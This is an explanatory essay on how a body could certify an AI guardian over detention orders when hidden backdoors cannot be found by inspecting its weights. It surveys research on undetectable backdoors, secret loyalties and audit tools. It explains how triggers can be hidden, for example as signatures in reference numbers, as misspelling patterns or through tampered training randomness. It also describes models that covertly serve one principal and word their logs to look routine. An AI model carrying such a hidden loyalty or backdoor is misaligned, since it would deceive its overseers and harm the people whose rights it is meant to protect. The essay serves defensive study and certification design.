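# Institutional designs for certifying a rights-enforcing AI when its weights cannot be verified

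## What is a rights-enforcing AI, and why can its weights not certify it?

A rights-enforcing AI, or guardian, is an AI system with a standing duty, and some power, to enforce stated rights. This power distinguishes it from an adviser such as a legal research tool, which can flag an unlawful order but cannot stop it. A guardian must enforce those rights against everyone, including the officials who commissioned it, so whoever builds it has a reason to include a planted exception, which is a hidden condition, added on purpose, under which the guardian fails in its duty or serves someone else. Ordinary citizens cannot check for planted exceptions themselves, so they have to rely on a certifying body, an institution that vouches to the public that the guardian will keep its commitments and that needs grounds for doing so.

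Suppose a country passes a law under which no prison may admit anyone until an AI guardian has released the detention order. The guardian reads each order and its attachments, checks for what the statute requires (a stated offence, a judge's approval, a time limit) and blocks the order if something essential is missing. But as a favour to the interior minister's office, the contractor who trained the guardian made it release any order from that office, lawful or not, that carries a mark only the office knows how to make. It checks all other orders properly. When the police arrest a journalist without stating an offence, and the order carries the mark, the guardian releases it and the log shows a routine release.

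A builder who expects auditors will tie the exception to an input that they are very unlikely to try, such as the mark. If the exception covered everything under the office's letterhead, the first auditor to submit an unlawful order in the office's name would discover it. A planted exception that a particular input sets off is called a backdoor, and the input is called its trigger.

### Why build one at all

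The published argument closest to a guardian is in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which examines whether artificial general intelligence, AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would let institutions stay stable for millions of years. A passage marked as speculative considers parties who disagree about values but would accept a compromise. They face a commitment problem because each expects the other to break a settlement once it has the strength, so a settlement that would benefit both never happens or does not last. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the parties might jointly design an AI system whose goals represent the compromise, then give it enough power, including military power if necessary, to enforce the terms on all of them. A government and an opposition that each fear arrest under the other's rule face the same commitment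 problem, and the detention guardian is a small version of this remedy.

Finnveden and colleagues list basic human rights among the things people might want to secure reliably for a very long time. They also warn that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, and they lean towards institutions that resist all sources of change except a few endorsed ones, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They say a system that prevents the use of weapons of mass destruction could misjudge borderline cases and still work if it stopped every egregious use and seldom interfered with normal life. The same tolerance could apply to the detention guardian in a dispute over whether a time limit expired at noon or midnight, but not to an error that one of the parties chose.

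The arrangement depends on each party believing that the enforcer has the agreed goals and no others. Finnveden and colleagues expect designers to gain that confidence by testing the system extensively in simulated situations and by using tools that let supervisors read its reasoning. They propose these checks mainly to catch goals that come out wrong or drift over time. A rival who helps build the enforcer is harder to guard against, because the rival knows which tests are coming. The stakes are also higher than with human enforcers. Finnveden and colleagues observe that many governments have fallen because soldiers or security forces joined a coup or let one proceed, and that automated forces loyal to the regime would prevent this. An enforcer with a planted exception would also imprison a journalist whom a human prison officer might refuse to admit.

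The objection that such power should stay with people became a public dispute in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a common view inside the AI company Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decision-making to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that people should have agency over the future. Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering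 free will and writing that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). The Straits Times, in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), noted that his post did not address the earlier remarks.

The dispute was about superintelligence and society at large, and a guardian over detention orders has a much narrower role. It can veto a detention but cannot order an arrest, and the parliament that set it up can amend the statute it applies, so it might meet Amodei's standard of democratic legitimacy. The objection still has some force. A veto over the police is real power, and the more easily a majority can overrule the guardian, the less it protects anyone from that majority.

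A good average is the right kind of evidence against ordinary error, but it is hardly evidence against a planted exception, since the person who planted it wants a spotless record on everything but a handful of orders. One argument for handing decisions over to machines is therefore weak here. Mills reports that its proponents point to self-driving cars and say that people should drive far less once statistics show that the machine is the safer driver. If the track record cannot settle whether a guardian AI is safe, the obvious next step is to inspect its internals.

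### What there is to look at

A modern AI model is a very long calculation. It takes an input, such as the text of an order, as numbers, then multiplies, adds and transforms them through a series of layers to produce an answer. The result depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set by training. A large model has billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights. For each example, the training program compares the model's output with the desired one and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the detention guardian sorts lawful orders from unlawful ones. Whatever leads it to require a judge's approval is spread across the weights rather than written by a programmer in a line of code.

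Training involves randomness at several points, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. Computers generate this randomness from a seed, a number that a fixed procedure expands into a stream of random-looking digits. The same program, data and seed should produce the same weights, but changing the seed produces different weights that do the job about as well. A great many sets of weights would therefore make an acceptable guardian, and an auditor has no reason to expect one over another, which a dishonest trainer can exploit.

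An auditor can submit orders to the AI and study its answers, or take the full list of weights and analyse it with any available software. The second method looks decisive because nothing is hidden from the auditor.

### Backdoors that pass the audit

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model can perform well in tests and still contain a hidden backdoor. In its example, a bank hires a company, "Snoogle", to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the model on held-back applications and finds it accurate. But Snoogle also sells customers instructions for altering a few digits of the requested amount so that the model always approves the loan.

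Their definition compares two ways of training a classifier that answers either −1 ("block") or +1 ("release"). The honest procedure, Train, returns a classifier h. A backdoor is a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor is a rival training procedure that returns a classifier g and a secret key. Activate lets whoever holds the key flip the model's answer by slightly changing the input. Given an input x and the key, it returns an input x′ such that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ, for some small γ, and g(x′) = −g(x).

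The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell g from h. Let A be any test that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and let A output 1 when it classes a model as suspect. Undetectability requires that

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(g) = 1]|

be negligible, smaller than one over any power of the problem size once that size is large enough. The auditor then accuses honest and backdoored models at practically the same rate. Under black-box undetectability, A may only submit inputs and read the answers. Under white-box undetectability, A receives the complete description of the model, weights included. Both terms describe the auditor's access, whatever the attacker's may have been.

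For the black-box case, Goldwasser and colleagues give a construction that works on any model. They start from a simple checksum. The input is divided into n groups of digits, and a small added circuit takes over the answer whenever the groups match a secret pattern. A given input has a 2 to the power −n chance of matching by accident, and they have n around 2,048 in mind, so testing will practically never hit a match. Anyone who knows the pattern can make an input match by changing at most n entries. However, reading the circuit or seeing enough triggered inputs also reveals the pattern.

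A digital signature fixes most of this. The holder of a private key computes a signature from a message, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, but nobody without the private key can feasibly produce one. The trainer builds the public key and a checking routine into the guardian, alongside the ordinary classifier. The minister's office drafts its unlawful order, signs the text, and hides the signature in details that no one reads, such as the end of a long reference number. When the routine finds a valid signature, it overrides the classifier. To catch the guardian misbehaving, an auditor would have to forge a signature. Even someone with many past triggered orders could not feasibly make a new one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all cryptography makes the same assumption.

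A white-box audit of the weights might still expose this backdoor by revealing a signature-checking routine that no honest trainer would have put there. Even then, the auditors could not find an order that triggers it.

### Tampering with nothing but chance

The white-box construction leaves no such routine behind. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, in which the first layer of a small network consists of random numbers that training never touches, and training sets only the final layer. The classifier's answer is the sign of

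Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨rᵢ, x⟩ + cᵢ)),

where each rᵢ is a random vector drawn from the ordinary bell-curve distribution, ⟨rᵢ, x⟩ is its inner product with the input, each cᵢ is a random shift, and the wᵢ are the weights that training sets.

The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector s and draws the rᵢ from a different distribution, in which every ⟨rᵢ, s⟩ lies extremely close to a whole number plus one half. To trigger the backdoor, the key-holder adds s to the input. This shifts the quantity inside each cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π. Each cos θ becomes −cos θ, so the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

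The doctored distribution looks like a bell curve cut into thin parallel slices along one hidden direction (cryptographers call it "Gaussian pancakes"). For anyone who doesn't know the direction, telling it from the ordinary bell curve is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on these problems being hard. Anyone who could audit these models efficiently could therefore also solve those problems efficiently.

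Goldwasser and colleagues stress that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor while running the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. A certifying body could therefore write the training code, supply every example and demand a mathematical proof that the contractor had used both, and the contractor could still deliver a backdoored model unless someone had also verified that the numbers were random.

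The construction has two weaknesses. The trigger is the same vector s for every input, so anyone who obtains a single order before and after alteration can subtract one from the other to recover s and use the backdoor freely. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, identify a more damaging weakness, which is that an outsider without the key can efficiently find input changes that fool the model at least as well as the backdoor does. A guardian of this type would be unfit for service even if nobody had tampered with it. The construction still demonstrates the detection limit, which is that full access to the weights does not guarantee that an auditor can find what a trainer has hidden there.

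### How far the proofs reach

The white-box proofs of 2022 cover random Fourier feature networks and networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In the ReLU network, the trainer hides slightly more variation along one secret direction, and the proof assumes that finding such a direction, a problem known as sparse PCA, is computationally hard. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee for the ReLU network is weaker than the usual cryptographic standard, because the auditor's advantage shrinks towards zero but is not negligible in the strict sense. In both networks, the layer that carries the backdoor keeps its initial random weights. Practical networks train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box backdoor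 planted in the starting weights would survive that training.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to deep networks and language models, but it assumes that even an honest developer obfuscates the model before release. The developer converts the network into a logical circuit, scrambles the circuit to make it unreadable, and converts it back into a network. The scrambling must meet a demanding standard called indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that any two circuits of equal size that always give the same answers look alike once scrambled.

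The dishonest developer inserts a password check just before scrambling the circuit. The check stretches the password into a longer string and compares the result with a number stored in the circuit. If that number were truly random, almost certainly no password would fit, so the check would do nothing and the scrambled circuit would look like an honest one. Nobody can efficiently tell a truly random number from one generated from a password, so the circuit with a working password looks honest too.

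In a language model, the password has to be hidden in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues assume a method for hiding it and sketch one in which a pattern of misspellings encodes the secret digits. An order from the minister's office with the right typing errors would then switch the guardian to a second, hidden model. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues judge this kind of obfuscation to be far from practical use. A certifying body can also simply refuse any obfuscated guardian, since the theorem does not apply to models released without obfuscation.

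The proof by Bogdanov and colleagues covers deep networks and needs no obfuscation, but it requires three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. The remaining layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a bounded range. The distributions of honest and backdoored weights are then so close that no test, however much computing power it uses, can tell them apart with an advantage of more than roughly √(m/n).

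The backdoor instead lets its owner take any input and produce a second, distinct input that the model treats as nearly the same. In the detention case, this might let an unlawful order receive the same verdict as a lawful one. But the difference between the two inputs is fixed in advance, and it is far from clear that the office could make that difference carry a useful meaning.

For image classifiers of the kind that engineers actually use, Eggen and colleagues conjecture that comparable backdoors are undetectable, and do not prove it.

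A guardian that reads detention orders would most likely be a large language model, trained through all its layers and delivered without obfuscation. None of these proofs covers such a model. Goldwasser and colleagues' claim that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions applies to auditors who can only submit queries and, where auditors can read the weights, to the particular networks analysed in their paper. It does not show that every planted exception in a modern model is undetectable, and some will be clumsy. They think that a backdoor planted by doctoring the training data would probably show up under existing statistical tests. Their definition of a backdoor also leaves out a secret loyalty, in which the model uses its own judgement to covertly advance one actor's interests and may need no trigger.

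### What a certificate could rest on instead

Nobody has proved that a backdoor in a large language model is undetectable, but that does not give the certifying body a test that finds one. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the practical contest between planting and detecting backdoors as a game of cat and mouse, and a certificate that the public must trust for years cannot depend on the detectors being ahead on the day of the audit. Inspection is still worth doing, because an auditor who finds a signature check in the weights has reason enough to reject the guardian. But a clean result is not enough to certify it, because the result is equally consistent with an honest guardian and with one whose builder hid a backdoor carefully.

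A certificate therefore has to rest on how people made the guardian and how they use it. Four designs try to provide such grounds, though few authors have proposed any of them for guardians specifically, and much of the thinking comes from cryptography, software security and arms control. In the first, the certifying body trains the guardian itself, so that no contractor ever holds the training secrets (the random seeds, unpublished data and signing keys that would let their holder shape or alter the model unseen). In the second, several parties who distrust one another share control of the training, so that none of them can plant an exception alone. In the third, guardians from independent developers vote on each detention order and give no answer when too few of them agree. In the fourth, the guardian is replaced at intervals with one trained from new random weights, so that anyone who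 wants an exception has to plant it again each time.

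## Who could plant an exception, and what would each need to reach?

Each of the four designs keeps certain people away from certain parts of a guardian's training or use, so its value depends on who wants the exception and what that party can already reach. In *AI Integrity*, a study of tampering with AI systems the US government uses, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) profile four kinds of attacker: states, insiders, terrorist organisations, and AI systems with unintended goals. They expect terrorists to manage only crude attacks, and an AI system that pursues its own goals is a different problem from a person who hides an instruction in one. That leaves states and insiders. Banerjee and Aarne count executives among the insiders, but a developer can also plant an exception as company policy, so it needs separate treatment.

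### The developer and its executives

The developer gathers the data, writes the training code, picks the random seeds and holds the finished weights. It may only want to do a favour for a ministry that awards contracts, as in the detention example, or its leaders may want power for themselves. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a state, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar judge that leaders of AI projects pose a greater risk of secret loyalties than government officials or foreign adversaries do. They describe how a chief executive could create such loyalties without any other human knowing. The executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems and orders those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation passes the loyalty to its successors, until a loyal model reaches an institution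 such as the army.

The coup scenario assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in several fields, but an executive could corrupt a detention guardian with much less. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents. Volkswagen's is the closest to a planted exception, because software in its diesel cars detected when an official emissions test was running and cut emissions during it, so the finished cars passed when regulators tested them.

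A developer mainly has to fear exposure, which could bring fraud charges and end the company's government business. Employees are the people most likely to notice, but the coup scenario starts by removing them. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, suggests that an overseer could also search the record of what people typed, since an executive who has AI systems do the work must instruct them in something close to ordinary language. The record is useful only if the executive cannot edit it or turn off the logging. Forethought therefore asks for security that holds against senior executives, but concedes that a powerful leader might dismantle many safeguards on the way to seizing power.

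### An employee acting alone

Employees can reach only what their jobs give them access to. The most exposed stage is post-training, when a developer trains a general model further for a particular task, such as judging detention orders. Post-training data come mostly from private sources, so outsiders can rarely access them, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet them less strictly than text from the public internet. Junior engineers work with these data and the weights every day, and their actions attract less attention than an executive's.

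Banerjee and Aarne list ideology, personal grievance and recruitment by a foreign intelligence service as motives for tampering with a model. They discount money because ransomware and theft pay better. Money might matter more with a guardian over detention, because a gang leader would pay well for one that blocked a lawful arrest.

One employee could probably plant a simple backdoor. Banerjee doubts that a lone researcher could instil a secret loyalty without a lot of help from AI, and colleagues who continue the training may unknowingly erase it. Prosecution is a real threat to an individual, although Banerjee and Aarne know of no case testing whether the main US computer-crime statute covers employees who subvert a model through access they legitimately hold. Code reviewers and access logs give the developer a fair chance of noticing an exception, and once the developer has traced it to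 one person, it can shut that person out for good.

### A state, foreign or domestic

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. A foreign intelligence service might want a guardian that refuses to let the police hold its agents. It could break into the developer's network, recruit an employee, compromise a supplier or trick staff into handing over credentials. It could also try to influence training from outside by planting text on public web pages. Budget hardly limits such a service, but the risk of attribution does, because discovery damages diplomatic relations and possibly leads to sanctions. It also has a limited stock of undisclosed software flaws and may not want to use one on a minor target. The developer's security staff or the victim country's intelligence services could notice the intrusion.

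Banerjee and Aarne's analysis treats the government mainly as the victim, but with a detention guardian the government is also a suspect. It can choose the contractor, supply past detention orders as training examples, and run the guardian on a ministry's servers. It may also be able to legally compel a developer to cooperate and stay silent. Forethought addresses this case more directly and names heads of state and military officials, alongside AI executives, as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Sanctions do not deter a government from tampering with a system at home, and the prosecutor who would bring charges may answer to the minister whose servers run the guardian. Courts, journalists and voters could still act against the government, but only if someone shows them evidence of the tampering.

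### Parties and points of access

The table below adapts Banerjee and Aarne's profiles to the detention guardian. It adds a column for the home government and a row for random seeds. Banerjee and Aarne mention seeds only as something a developer might record, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that controlling the random numbers can be enough to plant a backdoor.

| | Developer's leadership | Employee acting alone | Foreign state | Home government |
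|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | All of it | Datasets the employee works on | Public web pages; private data through a recruit or a break-in | Records it supplies, such as past orders |
| **Training code** | All of it | Own changes, subject to review | Through a recruit or a break-in | Through a willing or compelled developer |
| **Random seeds** | Chooses them | Only when running the training job | Through a recruit or a break-in | Through a willing or compelled developer |
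| **Finished weights** | Holds them | Only if able to replace the approved file | Through a recruit or a break-in | From delivery onwards |
| **Deployment** | Full control if it hosts the guardian | Little, unless in operations | Through a break-in | Full control if a ministry hosts the guardian |
| **Main deterrent** | Fraud charges, lost contracts | Dismissal, prosecution | Diplomatic costs, sanctions | Courts, press, voters |
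| **Who could notice** | Staff, outside auditors | Colleagues, access logs | Security staff, intelligence services | Developer's staff, the opposition's experts |

Swapping out an approved model is easier to detect than tampering during training. Banerjee and Aarne worry about an attacker who trains a corrupted model elsewhere and substitutes it for the approved one. A certifying body can catch this by comparing the two files' fingerprints, or hashes, which are short numbers computed from a file that in practice change whenever the file does. During training, however, the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed approved file to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne say that checking integrity at that stage needs further research. They regard doctored training data as the main danger.

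Parties in different columns can also work together. A minister who persuades a chief executive to cooperate gains everything listed in the developer's column and control over the servers, and the executive gains some protection from prosecution.

### From a fixed trigger to a loyalty

Attackers can also plant different kinds of exception. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, use the term secret loyalty broadly enough to include some triggered backdoors. Their own summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, places such models on two scales. The first is how widely the loyalty activates, from a single password to a constant watch for opportunities. The second is how freely the model can then act, from one fixed action to whatever it judges would benefit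 the actor it serves, whom they call the principal.

The guardian that releases any order carrying the office's mark has a narrow trigger and a fixed action. A guardian that releases every order against a critic of the minister has a wider trigger and the same fixed action. A guardian with the widest trigger and the most flexible action would weigh each order for its effect on the minister, release an unlawful one only when the stakes justified the risk, and word the log entry to look routine. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models of early 2026 lacked the intelligence and situational awareness to scheme this way, but expected models to acquire both in the near future.

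An AI can have an undisclosed preference for one person without anyone intending it. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to the summary by Kwon and colleagues, xAI called this an unintended result of the information the model had about its own origins. An outside auditor who found the same behavior in a guardian would struggle to tell whether anyone had put it there.

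An exception is also easier to hide in a guardian because a guardian can fail by omission. Test models with planted behaviours usually do something conspicuous, such as write insecure code or print a fixed insult. A corrupted guardian only fails to block an order, and releasing orders is most of its work. Anyone who reads the file can see the mistake if the order lacks a judge's approval, but if the question is whether "threat to public order" states an offence precisely enough, an uncorrupted guardian might release the order too.

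With enough cases, an auditor can statistically distinguish an honest guardian from a disloyal one. Suppose an honest guardian wrongly releases 10 per cent of such doubtful orders, while a disloyal one releases 20 per cent of those aimed at the minister's critics and 10 per cent of the rest. An auditor could write two sets of orders that differ only in whether the person named is a critic. With about 200 orders in each set, the auditor would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the conventional 5 per cent significance level. Real records would rarely suffice, because a ministry might send only a dozen such orders a year. The auditor must also suspect this minister and this kind of order, and the guardian must not recognise the test.

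### What audits find in practice

The main result of Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) is how much an auditor's suspicions matter. They further trained three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights) of Qwen-2.5, a freely available language model. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit one particular politician if acted on, the altered models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met this condition, and in at most one of 100 conversations about other politicians.

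Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by prompting alone, without looking at the weights, and varied what the auditor knew. They used five techniques, such as asking the model outright or writing the first words of its reply, and collected 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge. Auditors detected nothing when they knew only that a model might have a hidden objective, when they were told to look for a secret loyalty, or when they were told the condition that triggered the loyalty but not the politician. When they knew the politician but not the condition, detection rates ranged from 0 to 17 per cent, depending on technique and model size.

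Knowing both was not enough to tell whether a model was loyal. Petri, an automated auditing agent, held 20 conversations with each model, and the researchers found loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of them. But the unaltered version of the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations, because the prompts were extreme enough to draw them out. Comparing the true principal with other politicians worked better. When Lamerton and Roger did this with the five techniques on the mid-sized model, they got loyal answers 18 per cent of the time for the true principal and 4 to 8 per cent for the alternatives.

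The rates are low partly because the test models showed their loyalty less reliably in audit conversations than in the conversations built to measure it. Lamerton and Roger expect a well-resourced attacker to close that gap. An auditor who guessed the right circumstances could then confirm the behaviour more easily, but it would be more dangerous if nobody guessed them. Their samples are small, and methods that examine the weights might do better.

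Inspecting the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how worrying 100 random training conversations looked. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven top-rated conversations were poisoned ones. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three top-rated conversations was, which would still be enough to start an investigation. They caution that subtler data could evade such a monitor. An auditor also has to receive the real data, and the developer's leadership decides what to hand over.

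Audits do better against a wider range of behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, among them a secret loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. When it used conversation alone, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5 per cent of attempts. This rose to 58 per cent with its best tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts. Tools for examining the models' internal workings helped less. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might score higher. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, but a guardian's exception would not.

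### Microsoft's scanner and other searches for triggers

Fixed triggers leave more evidence for an auditor to find. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model to produce fragments of its training data, collects strings that recur, and checks how the model reacts to each. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. An approximate trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact wording.

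The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced one fixed sentence, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. On a harder task, in which the trigger made the model write insecure code, it detected five of six. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and all had learned their backdoors from poisoned examples during fine-tuning, which is extra training on a chosen dataset. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. They tested fixed triggers, not ones that depend on context, and they warn that an attacker could adapt. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

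This scan might well catch a careless contractor who taught the guardian a fixed phrase, but it would probably miss the signature backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. That backdoor's trigger differs for every order, so the scan has no recurring string to recover, and the builder adds the backdoor as a checking routine rather than teaching it through examples. A guardian's triggered response is also an ordinary release, which stands out less than a fixed insult.

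Other detectors relax some of these assumptions but add others. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. The imitation never learns the hidden behaviour, so prompts close in meaning to the trigger stand out even if none contains it. Across eight backdoored models, the method ranked relevant prompts well above chance. An attacker who knew the method and tried a natural way around it could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. However, the auditor needs a clean reference model, which is a problem if the same attacker could have reached both models.

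In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume what a guardian's auditor would know, which is the behaviour to fear but not its trigger. In a collection of about 800 backdoored models, they identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well by trying candidate words one by one and measuring their effect. However, they had put the true trigger on the list of roughly 24,000 candidates, and a real auditor's list would not include the ministry's secret mark by chance. No method they tested reliably exposed every backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by meaning rather than by a fixed string, and could reconstruct the condition in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

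### Serious, addressable, or good enough already

These results support a modest case for inspection. Most people who tamper with a model will use a known technique, perhaps badly, rather than invent new cryptography, and a certifying body that runs several unrelated detectors has a good chance of catching them. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, from the weights alone and without running the models. The detection limit concerns carefully built backdoors, so it does not rule out catching an employee with a grudge who builds a cruder one.

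Khilar also reports that attackers who adapted to the method broke it. The parties in the table with the most access can adapt most easily. A developer's leadership can run every published detector on the guardian before delivery and keep trying until the result is clean, while a lone employee may get one attempt and no chance to check it. The modest case is therefore strongest against the lone employee, the attacker who worries the certifying body least.

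Kwon and colleagues are more hopeful that the threat can be addressed, although they find gaps in every current layer of defence. Harmless-looking data can carry a hidden trait, a model may detect that it is being tested, loyalty to a person is hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about them, and an attacker inside the developer could also corrupt the monitoring system. They are hopeful because a secret loyalty has a beneficiary, so an auditor can test for favouritism towards named candidates, whereas a model that goes wrong by accident might pursue almost any goal.

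Banerjee argues from this that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. He counts roughly 25 high-priority principals, such as senior officials in powerful states and the heads of AI companies, and another 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every technical insider. He also suggests, only as a possibility, that defenders with comparable skill and computing power could reproduce an attacker's method and study the traces it leaves.

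Lamerton and Roger accept the strategy but doubt that an auditor could run enough tests. The auditor has to test each principal under each condition that might activate the loyalty, and the list of conditions has no obvious end. Their auditors who knew the politician but not the condition still missed the loyalty most of the time. This objection is hard to answer for a general-purpose assistant, but a detention guardian reads only detention orders, so an auditor might plausibly reduce the conditions to 40 kinds of doubtful order. With 25 principals, that makes 1,000 combinations. Testing them all at the 5 per cent level would produce about 50 false alarms from an honest guardian, so the auditor would need a stricter threshold and about 600 orders per combination instead of 200. The total is 600,000 test orders, plus more for comparison, which a machine could feasibly process.

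Such a sweep could expose a guardian that favours the minister, but it would miss one that waits for the office's mark, since no test order would carry that mark. Banerjee wants planting a loyalty to be difficult enough, and the consequences severe enough, that a rational actor would not try. This requires a credible, though not certain, chance of detection and a credible response. An employee who would go to prison if a colleague discovered the planted loyalty has reason to hesitate. Detection and response are both least credible against a home government, which may control the servers, the prosecutors and the choice of auditor.

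## Can an exception be made harmless without being found?

A certifying body that could neutralise any planted exception without finding it could buy a guardian from a contractor it distrusts, treat it and deploy it. Most of the new institutions would then be unnecessary. This idea has become more appealing as detection has come to look weaker. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended the detection limit to image classifiers of standard design, again assuming that sparse PCA is hard. They conclude that researchers should look for ways to neutralise backdoors without identifying them. The usual remedy, further training on clean data, weakened their backdoor in some tests but not in others.

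Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing an exception without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there were none. In their motivating case, which closely resembles that of the detention guardian, a contractor has secretly arranged for favoured taxpayers to pass a tax authority's fraud screening.

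### Correcting a faulty adding machine

The method goes back to work in the 1980s on correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, but gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. If 37 + 45 is one of those inputs, running the program again will produce the same wrong answer.

The user can instead ask for the sum indirectly. With n = 100, the user picks a random number, say 81, and asks for 37 + 81, which is 18 modulo 100. The user then asks for 45 − 81, which is 64, and for 18 + 64. The answer is 82, the same as 37 + 45, because the two 81s cancel.

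Each of the three calls has a 15 per cent chance of error, so one run fails at most 45 per cent of the time. That is worse than asking directly, but every run uses a new random number, so repeated runs can be expected to give the correct answer at least 55 per cent of the time. If n is large, the majority answer over 1,001 runs is wrong less than once in a thousand times. The user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong. Computer scientists call a problem random self-reducible if the answer to any particular case can be worked out in this way from the answers to random cases.

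The assumption that errors are scattered at random matters because an attacker would place them deliberately. For example, a program that failed only when the right answer was 82 would err on 1 per cent of inputs modulo 100. The right answer to the third call is always 82, so every run would fail. Protecting against an attacker therefore requires choosing the random questions more carefully.

### Three kinds of problem with a proof

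Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that removal works for three kinds of problem. In the simplest, the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs, such as compensation that adds a fixed sum for each day in custody and each day of lost wages. To settle one case, the defender draws two random cases that lie on a straight line with it, runs the suspect model on both, and extends the line through the two answers to estimate the answer for the original case. Each of the two drawn cases, taken alone, is an ordinary random case, so a model that is accurate on nearly all ordinary cases will usually answer both correctly, whatever it does on the case the attacker cares about. The defender repeats this and takes the median estimate.

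The number of questions does not grow with the number of inputs, n, but the error in the final answer can. The basic method can magnify small inaccuracies about 20n times, and the attacker can still shift the final answer within that margin. The same approach works for polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 random cases on the line. The error then grows roughly as n to the power d, and some growth of this kind is unavoidable.

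The third proof covers yes-or-no rules about yes-or-no inputs. If yes counts as +1 and no as −1, any such rule is a weighted sum of products of the inputs, known as its Fourier expansion. The rule is Fourier-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least some threshold τ in size. Suppose the detention statute came down to three ticks, for a stated offence (x₁), a judge's approval (x₂) and a time limit (x₃). The rule "release only if all three are present" is then

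f(x) = −3/4 + 1/4 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃),

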